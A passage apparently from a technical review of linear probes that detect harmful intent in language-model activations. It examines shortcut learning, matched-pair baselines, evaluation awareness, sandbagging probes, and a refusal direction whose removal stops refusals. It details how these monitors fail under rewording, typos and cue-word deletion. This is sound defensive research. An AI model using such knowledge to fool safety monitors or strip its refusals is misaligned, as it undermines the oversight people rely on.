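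In an example with four pairs at topic levels 0, 3, 6 and 9, the benign requests score 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the shift, and the malicious ones score 1, 4, 7 and 10. The malicious request scores higher within every pair, but the AUROC across all the requests is only 0.63 because benign requests on dangerous topics outscore malicious ones on milder topics. Scores along the normal don't depend on topic, so the AUROC there is 1. A monitor receives requests without their partners, so for detection the AUROC matters more than success within pairs.

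The ranking reverses when the directions are used to change the model's behaviour. Adding (1, 0) adds one unit of malicious intent and nothing else, whereas adding (1, −1) adds two units of malicious intent and removes one unit of dangerous topic, so any change in behaviour would be hard to attribute to intent.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) draws the same distinction, calling a linear probe a filter and the difference in means a pattern. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the gap by moving gradually from one to the other with the formula

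w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ v

where Σ is the covariance within the classes, a matrix that describes how activations spread around their own class average, and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the difference in means, while a smaller one corrects for the spread and moves the direction towards the normal. In three models, tested on truthfulness and sentiment, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best closer to the difference in means in all six combinations of model and concept. Neither concept is intent, but the result makes it risky to assume that one vector will serve both purposes.

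### Earlier uses of contrastive pairs

Researchers were using contrastive pairs in this way some years before they applied them to user intent. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes statements and their negations and trains a probe without being told which are true. It relies on the fact that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. In the version that Schouten and Bloem tested, training minimizes the average over pairs of

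[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²

The second term discourages the trivial answer of 0.5 for everything. The formula doesn't refer to truth, so any property that flips within the pairs can satisfy it.

Schouten and Bloem replaced this training with a matrix calculation that returns a list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the pairs contrast along it. Their method cannot distinguish the normal from the shift, because its equations force the two to be equal. The eigenvalues are still a useful check on the pairs, since the first should be much larger than the rest if the pairs isolate one property.

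Two eigenvalues stood out on COPA, a set of questions about which of two events is more likely to be the cause or effect of a third. The examples with the strongest contrast along the top direction differed in sentiment, such as "His guests went hungry" and "His guests were gracious." This direction picked the right answer 53% of the time, close to guessing, while the second direction was right 70% of the time. The same check would suit request pairs. If the most extreme examples along the top direction contrast violent verbs with gentle ones, the direction probably represents the verbs rather than intent.

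Representation engineering, also from 2023, uses the main axis along which paired activations differ for both detection and steering. Contrastive activation addition followed in 2024. According to Bajwa and Poesio, it averages the differences over hundreds of matched multiple-choice pairs and then adds the result to the residual stream while the model writes. In each pair, one answer shows a behaviour such as sycophancy and the other doesn't.

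More recently, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied whether models can tell that someone is testing them. They used 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work. The prompts in each pair share a task but differ in framing, with phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They averaged the within-pair differences at the last token and tested the resulting directions on real conversations and on prompts from an honesty benchmark. In all six models, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, it fell below 0.5, so real conversations tended to score as more test-like than the benchmark prompts.

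Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets also differ in topic, style and length, but argue that these features are unlikely to dominate the direction because the pairs hold them fixed. Even so, these features can still affect the scores. In the toy example with the slanted topic axis, perfectly matched pairs gave the direction (1, 0), and topic still changed every score along it. Such a direction could separate two test sets by topic, with either set scoring higher, which may be what happened at the layers below 0.5. Random directions separated the sets less well, but this control can't distinguish awareness of testing from style or length.

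### Splitting the data and choosing a layer

A fair score requires requests that played no part in fitting the direction. A random split of paired data does not ensure this, because it often puts one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. The test request then closely resembles a training example with the opposite label, so a probe that has partly memorized its training data may do worse than chance. When the data include several paraphrases of the same malicious request, a random split instead inflates the score, because near-copies with the same label end up in both sets. Both members of a pair should stay on the same side of the split, as they do in Bajwa and Poesio's five-fold cross-validation, which fits on four fifths of the data, tests on the rest and repeats this for each fifth.

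Splitting by pair still leaves the training and test sets with tasks and phrasings in common. All pairs about whittling, for example, belong in the same set, as do the seven versions of each task in OpenSafeIntent. Grouping them this way tests whether the direction works on a new subject. Testing it on new wording also requires withholding some phrasings of the purpose, as Kwon's data allow. In the strictest split, every test request has both a new task and a new phrasing of the purpose. This split leaves out a lot of data, because requests that combine a training task with a withheld phrasing belong in neither set.

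The layer should also be chosen on data outside the test set. If a researcher tries 32 layers on the test set and reports the best, the score will be somewhat too high, because some layer will do well by luck. The figure of 0.7 for evaluation awareness is the best score across layers, so it may be slightly too high. Bajwa and Poesio chose their layers by cross-validation within the training data, which gave layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations. A good layer for one property is therefore a poor guide to the right layer for another, even in the same model. Token position and pooling method should also be chosen without the test set, since trying several and keeping the one that scores best on it inflates the score just as much.

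### High scores and two different directions

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) applied this kind of procedure to 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models came from four families, each with a base model, a chat model and a chat model altered to remove its tendency to refuse. Llorente-Saguer fitted each direction on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 benign ones from Alpaca, chose the layer using another 50 of each, and tested on 670 harmful and 750 benign requests, many from collections not used in fitting. Before fitting, Llorente-Saguer deleted final punctuation because it alone gave an AUROC above 0.99. Every AdvBench request ended in a full stop, and almost no Alpaca request did.

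The best method started from the difference in means and adjusted it to maximize a smooth approximation of the AUROC. Its mean AUROC was 0.982, against 0.975 for the plain difference in means. The gap was wider at a threshold where 1% of benign requests cause a false alarm. There, the adjusted direction caught 79.7% of harmful requests and the difference in means caught 70.6%.

A low false-alarm rate matters because most users are harmless. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are malicious. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the better probe catches about 8 of them and also flags about 100 benign requests, so more than nine in ten alerts are false. The AUROC covers every threshold, including many that no developer would use. In the Gemma-3 family, for example, the base model's direction had an AUROC of 0.922 on the chat model, but at 1% false alarms it caught only 17.5% of harmful requests, compared with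 75.1% for the chat model's own direction. Estimates at such strict thresholds are rough because 1% of 750 benign requests is only seven or eight. For one model, the 95% interval for the share of harmful requests caught by the difference in means ran from 50% to 76%.

Despite the paper's title, the fitting data were unmatched. They came from the same two collections as Zhou and colleagues' first experiment, so the classes differ in much more than intent, as in the (1, 3) case of the toy example. Llorente-Saguer did test on XSTest's safe prompts, which makes it less likely that the direction responds only to alarming words, but compared them with harmful requests from other collections instead of their unsafe partners. For all three harmful collections, the average AUROC was higher against XSTest than against Alpaca. This is odd, since Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's safe prompts to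 resemble unsafe ones. One possible reason is that XSTest consists of questions while AdvBench consists of instructions.

Llorente-Saguer also compared two ways of choosing tokens in the four chat models. One took the largest value of each number in the activation across the request's content tokens, and the other used the last template token before the answer. At the same layer, the resulting directions were about 73 degrees apart (a cosine of about 0.29). Each separated the classes with a mean AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of activation used to fit it. Removing the last-token direction and fitting again lowered the AUROC by 0.19 or more at the last token, but changed it by no more than 0.02 for the content tokens.

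This limits what "locating" can mean, because two researchers who each tried only one method could report, with equal confidence, nearly perpendicular vectors as the place where the model represents harmful intent. Llorente-Saguer describes each direction as specific to its extraction method and leaves open whether the two reflect one property or two. Because the data are unmatched, two properties are quite plausible. The content-token direction might depend more on the subject of the request and the last-token direction more on the coming response, especially since other researchers use the same last-token calculation to find a refusal direction. Repeating the comparison on pairs with the same topic would rule out at least one of these explanations.

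### Whether intent emerges with depth

Researchers sometimes fit a direction at every layer and interpret the resulting curve as a record of how the model works out what the user wants. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) report that the last token's alignment with a harm direction stays near zero in the early layers, then rises steadily on harmful prompts but stays flat or fluctuates on benign ones. They interpret this to mean that the model represents surface form early and intent later. Their detector, which uses the shape of the curve, achieved an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 86 to 89 out of 100 on the three models used for their control experiments.

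Those controls weaken the interpretation. Replacing the harm directions with random ones still gave scores of 77 to 80, and using only the early third of the layers gave 80 to 83. Using the first token, which cannot draw on the rest of the request, gave 79 to 82. Most of the score must come from something simpler than a gradual recognition of intent, perhaps the opening word or some other regularity in the data. The final layer alone gave 84 to 88, so the shape of the curve added less than two points.

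Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that the curve rises because jailbreaks reveal their purpose as the text unfolds. They confuse the order of the words with the order of the layers. When the model processes the last token, even the first layer has access to the whole prompt.

Other depth profiles look different. In three of Llorente-Saguer's four model families, the AUROC was above 0.92 from the early layers onwards, but in Qwen2.5 it fell below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which uses minimal pairs to look for digits in a model's activations, also reports a dip in a Qwen model, where accuracy fell to about 0.6 in the middle layers before recovering to about 0.9. A rise at the last token may only mean that attention has moved information there from earlier tokens. Comparing the last-token curve with one for the tokens that state the purpose would help to show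 whether the information was moved or first emerged at that layer. If it was already present at those tokens in an earlier layer, it did not first emerge where the last-token curve began to climb.

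## Checking whether the probe reads wording instead of intent

A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 can still depend on a trivial cue. Llorente-Saguer removed one, the full stop that ends AdvBench's requests but not most of Alpaca's, yet the two collections also differ in vocabulary and sentence form. The baselines included a random direction and the prompt's perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the model. Neither baseline would reveal a difference in vocabulary, so some of the remaining 0.98 may come from words alone.

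A probe can score well from wording alone, even in a model that has barely been trained. The open model Olmo 3 7B has public checkpoints from many stages of its training. In the earliest ones, whose weights are still close to random, the difference in means between harmful prompts and Alpaca instructions already separates the two with an AUROC of about 0.9. Such a network can't understand a request, but it turns each token into a different vector and passes traces of those vectors to later positions, which is enough to separate two vocabularies. Paraphrasing the test prompts lowers some of the early scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. The scores for violence and privacy stay near the maximum, so some other cue must survive the paraphrasing.

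Another warning sign is a probe that needs very few labelled examples. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B with public safety datasets, and on several of these, 32 labelled examples brought the score close to its ceiling. Wu and Wei attribute this to the wording, which reveals the label by itself in many of these datasets, though it could also mean that the model represents harm very clearly.

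### Four tests of a malicious-request probe

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied what such probes learn. They trained support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible gap, on the last token's activation in the final layer of seven chat models, from Gemma-3-4b to Qwen2.5-72B. Accuracy was above 98% when the training and test requests came from the same collections.

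They then trained the probes on Alpaca plus one of two malicious collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on requests from other sources. The probes correctly labelled 79% to 95% of the harmless requests in the Dolly collection, but between 0% and 43% of the malicious requests in AdvBench and HarmBench.

With ForbiddenQuestions as the malicious training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless requests than of HarmBench's malicious ones in six of the seven models. For Gemma-3-27b, it flagged about 10% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. The probe may have learned to distinguish questions from instructions, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and HarmBench are mostly instructions. Accuracy on malicious requests can also be low because all the scores shift downwards on new data. In that case, the probe may label everything benign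 while still ranking malicious requests above benign ones, and a new threshold would fix the problem. But a uniform shift can't explain why the probe flagged a larger share of harmless requests than malicious ones.

In the next test, Wang and colleagues replaced the probe with naive Bayes classifiers, which count words and short word sequences and treat each count as separate evidence. On the same splits as the probes, these scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. On data this easy, a probe would score about the same whether or not it relied on words, so the data can't be used to tell whether it does.

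In the third test, GPT-4o replaced harmful terms in the requests with harmless ones while preserving the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The rewritten requests were benign, but the probes labelled only 8% to 37% of them correctly. When GPT-4o then paraphrased them to remove their characteristic phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

These results fill three of the four possible combinations of content and form. For the probes that Wang and colleagues trained with Alpaca and tested on AdvBench and HarmBench, they are:

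| Content | Form | Share labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Original | Nearly all |
| Harmless | Original | 64% to 79% |
| Harmless | Paraphrased | 0% to 17% |
| Harmful | Paraphrased | Not tested |

Form had the larger effect, but content mattered too, since replacing a few words changed the label of between a fifth and a third of the requests. Paraphrased harmful requests were not tested. If the probes had labelled those benign as well, it would have shown that they were responding to little except form. The replacements may also have affected the labels. GPT-4o was instructed to choose words that sound or look like the original, with "lauder clothes" given as a substitute for "launder money". A model might represent some of these as misspellings or attempts to get past a filter, in which case labelling them harmful would be partly reasonable.

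Finally, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which use alarming words in harmless ways. False alarms at that rate are a serious fault in a monitor. But this test used only the safe half of XSTest, so it doesn't show whether the unsafe prompts would have scored higher.

### What the failures show about the model

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned instructional phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness. The evidence is strong and doesn't depend on a single method. Logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the rewritten requests. Probes at the first and middle layers did badly on new data too, although those at the first layer were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data.

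Even if the probe reads wording instead of intent, the activations may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The toy example with intent and topic shows how this can happen, if the second number now stands for sentence form. With malicious training requests at (1, 3), benign ones at (0, 0) and a threshold halfway between them, the difference in means flags a harmless request in the malicious form, at (0, 3), and misses a malicious request in an unfamiliar form, at (1, 0), even though the first number still separates the two.

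Wang and colleagues observed both of these failures. In the example, they occur even though the first number represents intent perfectly. Training did not favor the first number over the second because intent and form always changed together in the data. Training on pairs in which both requests had the same form would have produced the direction (1, 0) from the same activations.

Wang and colleagues plot the activations along their main axes of variation and find that malicious requests and their harmless rewrites fall into similar clusters. They base their stronger claim on this plot, taking it as a sign that structure shapes the representations more than meaning does. But such a plot shows only the directions along which prompts vary most, and a harm direction may not be among them. In Llorente-Saguer's 12 models, the harm direction lay about 82 degrees from the main axis of variation among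 benign prompts, so a plot along that axis would almost hide it.

Some of Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the models do distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. When asked whether requests were safe, three of the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time on AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly, so the probes had missed something the models could work out. But the prompt included the question, and a model may work out the answer only when asked. The test also used the original datasets, where alarming words are a good guide to harm, rather than the harmless rewrites. The contrast would have been much more convincing if the models had judged "How to make a bread" safe while the probes classified it as harmful.

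Training on matched data is a more direct way to find out what the activations contain. Wu and Wei built six datasets of minimal pairs, with up to a million examples each. For the general-harm dataset, Claude rewrote harmful requests as a real person might type them and wrote a harmless version of each. One harmful request asks which home printer makes passable twenty pound notes, and the harmless version asks the same about stage money. While generating the pairs, Wu and Wei tracked words that kept appearing on one side and put them on the other side in later pairs.

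They trained probes on 20 base models, which have not been through chat training, and measured the error as 1 − AUROC. On all six tasks, the lowest error a probe could reach fell with the size of the model according to

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions and A and α are constants fitted to each task and model family. On true and false statements, for example, the error fell from 0.18 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 in one with 72 billion, or about 14% for each doubling. A mere word cue should be about as visible in a small model as in a large one. The steady improvement suggests that the probes use something that larger models compute better.

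These probes also needed many more labels. On the true and false statements, a probe on the smallest model needed 8,200 examples to get halfway from guessing to its best score, and one on the largest needed 240. The need for more labels suggests that the pairs removed the easiest cues. But it isn't evidence that the probes detect intent, because swapping banknotes for stage money changes the object of the request and so its harmfulness.

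### Deleting the cue words

A simpler way to test whether a probe relies on particular words is to delete them. *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports that removing highly predictive words from the prompts lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several models. The paper interprets this as evidence that the probes rely strongly on surface artefacts, and describes them as sophisticated keyword counters.

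The first half of this interpretation is sound, because the AUROC of a probe that ignored the words would not have changed so much. But a probe that had lost all its information would score 0.5. An AUROC of 0.10 means the ranking is mostly reversed. Changing the sign of every score would raise the AUROC to 0.90, so something in the remaining text still separates the classes very well.

Deleting cue words can reverse a probe's ranking even if the probe reads only surface features. Suppose that a probe adds 5 to the score if a prompt contains a cue word and subtracts 1 if it is long, and that the malicious prompts are long and contain cue words, while the benign ones have neither property. Malicious prompts score 4 and benign ones 0, for an AUROC of 1. Without the cue words, the malicious prompts score −1 and the benign ones still score 0, so the AUROC falls to 0. This reversal comes from length,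 which has no more to do with intent than the cue words did. Deletion can also contribute by leaving gaps and broken grammar in the malicious prompts but not the benign ones. Deleting the same number of ordinary words from the benign prompts would show how much of the reversal this damage explains.

The paper's second test uses benign and malicious prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, which avoids deletion. It found further weaknesses in standard probes. The paper proposes Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains on pairs of such prompts so the shared words cannot help the probe tell them apart. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that this substantially improved robustness on same-vocabulary pairs, but calls the experiment a preliminary pilot. The method is sensible for the same reason that matched pairs recover (1, 0) in the toy example. A convincing result would need test pairs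 with new tasks and phrasings.

Deletion had milder effects in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026), which tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points out of 100. The problem also extends beyond probes on activations. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (2025) finds that safety filters for language models rely too heavily on keywords and get much worse when the keyword distribution shifts.

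### Comparing probes with text-only baselines

If a probe beats a text-only baseline on requests whose wording reveals little about intent, it must be using information that the baseline doesn't capture. Tsatsos ran this comparison in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, using four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The training data came from XSTest, where the unsafe questions reuse the alarming words of the safe ones. When splitting the data, Tsatsos kept each type of safe question with its unsafe counterpart and always tested on types that were absent from the training data. A second test used 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench.

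| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.51 | |
| Word counts | 0.68 | |
| Character sequences | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Probes on the four models | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.84 |

The probes beat the best text-only baseline by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, and they did so for every group of question types in every model. This is good evidence that the probes don't merely count keywords. On OR-Bench they led by 0.03 to 0.20, and for Llama-3.1-8B the uncertainty intervals of the probe and the baseline overlapped.

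How much a probe outperforms the baseline also depends on how good the baseline is. This one was trained on roughly 400 short questions, so it could not relate "murder" to "kill" unless both words appeared in them. The activations already encode such similarities from the model's training. A probe could therefore score higher by recognizing more dangerous words, without representing the intent they express together. A stricter baseline would average pretrained vectors for the individual words, which capture similarity of meaning but ignore order and context.

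Averages can also hide cues. Length alone had an overall AUROC of 0.51, close to chance, but its AUROC in individual groups ranged from 0.21 to 0.83 because unsafe questions tended to be longer in some groups and shorter in others. A probe tested on one of those groups could therefore benefit from length.

The benign prompts in the test matter at least as much as the probe. When Tsatsos compared the toxic OR-Bench prompts with ordinary Alpaca instructions, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.94. The AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.84 when the same toxic prompts were compared with benign prompts that sound harmful. A paper that reported only the first comparison would make the same probes look nearly perfect.

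At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, and at most 3% of the ordinary instructions. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, but the probes still seem to respond partly to how harmful a request sounds. Tsatsos also tried a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe questions, but it did not transfer well to OR-Bench, where it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts.

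In an exploratory check, Tsatsos looked for the vocabulary items that lie furthest along the difference in means between safe and unsafe questions. In Qwen2.5-14B, they included "anonymous", "sex", "rape" and "contraception". Tsatsos bases no conclusions on this list, but it would be strange for a direction that represents intent to produce it. The words look more like a list of sensitive topics, and most people who ask about contraception don't want to harm anyone.

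### Typos, technical terms and an added question

Typing errors are a convenient test because they change the text but usually not the user's intent. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benign requests from malicious ones, including prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model processes), jailbreaks and scams. They then added typing errors to the test messages, such as a neighbouring key, a stray capital or a full stop in place of a question mark. With an average of about three edits per message, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.993. In a separate check, a language model judged that the edits had preserved the intent in 94.6% of cases.

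The position of the error explains much of this. A typo turned the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect shrank to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. David and colleagues' probe used the activation at the end of the user's message, where the effect of changing the final punctuation has not yet faded. Replacing a final question mark with a slash turned that activation by 26 degrees, about three quarters of the typical angle between two different prompts. The full stops in AdvBench therefore appear where they most affect a probe that uses the last token.

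When David and colleagues appended a short fixed text to each message and measured after it, the loss from typos fell from 12 points to 0.6. This suggests that the information about malice was still there, a few tokens later. Training on messages with typos was less effective and left a loss of 3.7 points. Withholding whole datasets from training revealed a larger weakness, even without typos. The AUROC of five kinds of probe fell from about 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92.

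Technical vocabulary causes the opposite error, a false alarm on benign text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studied probes that detect conversations about biological and chemical weapons by scoring each token as it arrives. One sensitive term could push the score over the threshold in a harmless discussion between experts, even though earlier training data had included plenty of benign text from the same fields. He, Sel and colleagues attribute this to the way the probes combine token scores, which gives most weight to the few highest.

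Their alternative first averages the scores sₜ over the latest 16 tokens:

s̄ₜ = (1/16) · (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋₁₅)

It then scores the whole conversation as the mean of the eight largest of these averages. Training also penalizes uneven scores in benign conversations. Together, these changes raised the detection rate at 1% false alarms by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes of the same kind.

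He and colleagues argue that a single term can no longer decide the result because several windows must support it, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Consecutive windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one token's extreme score enters 16 windows and can raise all eight of the largest window scores. The penalty on uneven scores probably does more to prevent isolated alarms. Even evidence from separate parts of a conversation may not reflect intent, since a lecture on vaccines would mention pathogens throughout.

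A third line of work prompts the model to classify the request before the probe measures its activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended an instruction to label the input as malicious or benign and measured the activation at the end of that instruction. On datasets withheld from training, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points out of 100 in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 in Gemma-4-12B, but by only 0.6 in Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe's score was already close to the maximum.

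Most of the improvement in ranking must come from something other than the question's reference to the user's intent. When David and Fomin replaced "malicious/benign" with the labels "A/B", without explaining what they meant, the gains were still 3.6 points in Llama, 2.7 in Gemma and 1.2 in Qwen. In Llama and Gemma, the two versions were statistically equivalent. An irrelevant fact about the ocean had no effect in Llama but added 1.3 points in Gemma. Naming malice, however, somewhat improved detection at a strict false-alarm rate. Perhaps most of the ranking improvement occurs because an instruction to classify gathers information about the whole message in one place. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects real harmfulness.

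### A shortcut in the probe or a reaction in the model

When the word "kill" raises a probe's score, the probe may have learned a shortcut that the model doesn't use, which better training pairs would fix. Alternatively, the word may change what the model infers about the user, and the probe may be measuring that change accurately. Better training pairs would not remove this effect, because even an ideal probe for the model's inference would respond to the word.

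There is good evidence that models react to wording. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace some of this to safety training, which teaches a model to refuse by pairing harmful requests with refusals. Most of the wording in a harmful request is harmless. For example, a request for help faking a testimonial video also contains the phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video", so the training pairs those with a refusal too. Xue and colleagues call these harmless phrases refusal triggers. They extracted them by having GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request.

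A version of Llama 3 with weakened safeguards refused 3.6% of these harmless requests before safety training and 71% after training with a mixture of harmful and benign examples. Progressively looser paraphrases reduced this to 45%, so similarity to the training text mattered. But part of the effect was more general. In a related experiment with Alpaca as the benign data, the model refused 96% of a set of school math problems, which share little wording with requests for crime.

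Xue and colleagues also measured activations in a version of Llama 2 that they had trained only on refusals. They compared its activations on benign test questions with those on the extracted triggers. The questions that the model refused were closer to the triggers than the questions it answered. The activations themselves therefore reflect a learned association between innocent wording and harm in this model. The cause is the same as for the probes in *False Sense of Security*. Safety training that contrasts harmful requests with Alpaca also teaches the model to tell two datasets apart, and the model can learn the same shortcuts.

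Zhang and colleagues found that one unrelated harm word can sharply increase refusals. To measure the effect of individual words, they appended each of 24 harm words, such as "bomb", separately to each of 96 prompts and compared the activations just before the reply with those for neutral words of similar length. For 21 of the 24 words, the average difference pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine of 0.82 or more with the overall average). They used this direction to score 71,583 words in Qwen3.5-4B by how far each moved the activation towards refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime scored highest.

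The scores predicted how much each word changed refusals when Zhang and colleagues added 40 words to new prompts. The rank correlation between score and change was 0.92 in Qwen3.5-4B, where 1 is a perfect match, and between 0.54 and 0.96 in seven other models. Inside the network, most of the difference in activation at the harm word's own position is specific to that word. A component shared across harm words becomes dominant only later, at the positions just before the reply. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that sensitivity to words always comes from a flaw in the probe.

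It's less clear that the model is making a mistake about wording. When Zhang and colleagues added the ten highest-scoring words to harmless prompts, nearly all the refusals treated the added word as part of the request. A single word may have changed the intent that the model inferred. A human reader who saw a slur at the end of a recipe request might also wonder what the sender wanted.

Both explanations seem to be true in different cases. Wang and colleagues' probes failed on new data about as badly on base models as on chat models, so refusal training can't be the main reason for those failures. The probe is also mostly at fault for the typo results in *Latent Undertow*, since the activations had largely recovered a few tokens later. The refusal triggers and the word scores, however, concern the models' own behaviour.

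A researcher can test which explanation applies to a probe by changing one alarming word and recording the probe's score, the model's reply, and the model's answer when asked what the user wants. If only the score changes, the probe is probably at fault. If all three change, the model has probably reinterpreted the request. If the score and reply change but the answer doesn't, that suggests the word affects refusal more than inferred intent, although asking the question may itself change what the model infers.

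### Checks to ask for

Before treating a high probe score as evidence about intent, readers should look for a text-only baseline on the same splits. The baseline should use length, punctuation and character sequences as well as word counts, and the paper should report results for each group of requests. If a checkpoint from early in training is available, a probe's score on it is also useful, because a nearly random network encodes the words and almost nothing else. If the score on the full model is barely higher, the probe may not have needed the model to understand the requests.

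The test set should include both malicious and benign requests from at least one source not used in training. Accuracy on malicious requests alone can look poor because the threshold has shifted, or excellent because the probe flags everything, so the paper should report both the AUROC and the detection rate at a threshold chosen in advance. Some of the benign requests should sound dangerous and be scored separately, because a weak probe can still score well on easy ones.

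Rewritten requests should cover all four combinations of harmful or harmless content and original or changed form. The researcher should make the same edits to both classes, whether deleting words, adding typos or paraphrasing. If the AUROC then falls well below 0.5, the researcher should find out what is separating the classes in reverse before concluding that the information about intent is gone.

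The last check is to refit the probe on matched pairs, using the same activations. If a probe fails after training on AdvBench and Alpaca but succeeds after training on pairs with shared wording, the first training set caused the failure. If it still fails with plenty of pairs, at several layers and positions, that is much stronger evidence that the model doesn't represent the distinction between harmful and benign intent in a form a simple classifier can use.

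## Separating recognised harm from the decision to refuse

A chat model usually declines the malicious request in a pair and answers the benign one, even when their wording is perfectly matched. A probe at the last template token could therefore tell the two knife requests apart by whether the reply is about to start with "I can't" or "Choose a", without any information about what either user wants. Careful writing can't remove this difference when the model refuses because of the stated purpose, since changing the purpose also changes the reply.

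Researchers can separate recognised harm from refusal by reading activations before the model forms its reply, or by collecting cases where the model refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one. Zhao and colleagues did both, in response to an earlier finding about refusal.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction has a large effect on whether the models refuse. They computed this direction as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions at the post-instruction tokens. According to the summary in *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), adding the direction makes models refuse harmless requests, and removing it stops them from refusing harmful ones.

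*COSMIC* (2025), which builds on the same procedure, explains that the choice of position matters because template tokens capture less of the request's conceptual content and are close to where the model generates its first word. The method computes a candidate direction at each of the last five template positions in every layer.

Template tokens can still carry some of a request's content, because attention can move its subject forward to them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a case of this for a different kind of refusal, in which Qwen3-1.7B declines because it lacks the knowledge to answer. The ten vocabulary items closest to a trained probe's direction were all forms of "as", and the next was "there". Both words are common openings for such replies. The difference in means pointed in another direction, which also reflected the topic of the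 questions and how recent their subject matter was, so a researcher who used it would have mislabelled a partly topical vector as a refusal direction.

The same doubt applies to the 2024 direction, because the harmful and harmless instructions used to find it were not matched either. The steering results show that the direction affects refusals, but not whether it represents harmfulness or only a tendency to decline. According to Zhao and colleagues, researchers often assumed that the direction represented harmfulness and measured harmfulness by similarity to it.

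### Four groups of requests

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues collected both harmful and harmless requests, including some of each that a model refused and some that it answered. All were straightforward instructions without jailbreaks. The models were chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

The reason for using four groups is easiest to see in the arithmetic. Write HR and HA for the average activations on harmful requests that the model refused and answered, and SR and SA for the same averages on harmless (safe) requests. The usual contrast compares the two groups on which the model behaves as intended, and it splits into two parts:

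HR − SA = (HR − HA) + (HA − SA)

The first part changes the response while the requests stay harmful, and the second changes the harmfulness while the response stays the same. HR − SA alone does not show how much each part contributes, so measuring their contributions requires the two groups of mistakes, HA and SR.

Zhao and colleagues therefore used HR and SA as reference clusters and checked which of them each mistake resembled. One version of their score for an activation h is

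s(h) = cos(h, HR) − cos(h, SA)

which is positive when h lies closer to the refused harmful requests. The answer depended on the token:

| Request | Response | Closer cluster at the instruction token | Closer cluster at the post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless | Refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

Requests cluster by harmfulness at the instruction token, whatever the model goes on to do, and by response at the post-instruction token. Zhao and colleagues also tried the other template tokens and the three tokens before them, but the last instruction token was the only position where both groups of mistakes clustered by harmfulness in every model. This is slightly worrying because final punctuation also has its strongest effect on the activation there, as seen with David and colleagues' typing errors.

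The authors raise a counterargument to their reading of the post-instruction token. The activations there may still represent harmfulness, and the model may have misjudged these requests. If the model mistook a harmful request for a harmless one, it would answer the request, and the activation would lie among those of harmless requests. The last column of the table would then show mistaken judgements of harm instead of decisions about refusing. Clustering can't rule this out, so they turned to steering.

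### Asking the model whether a prompt could cause harm

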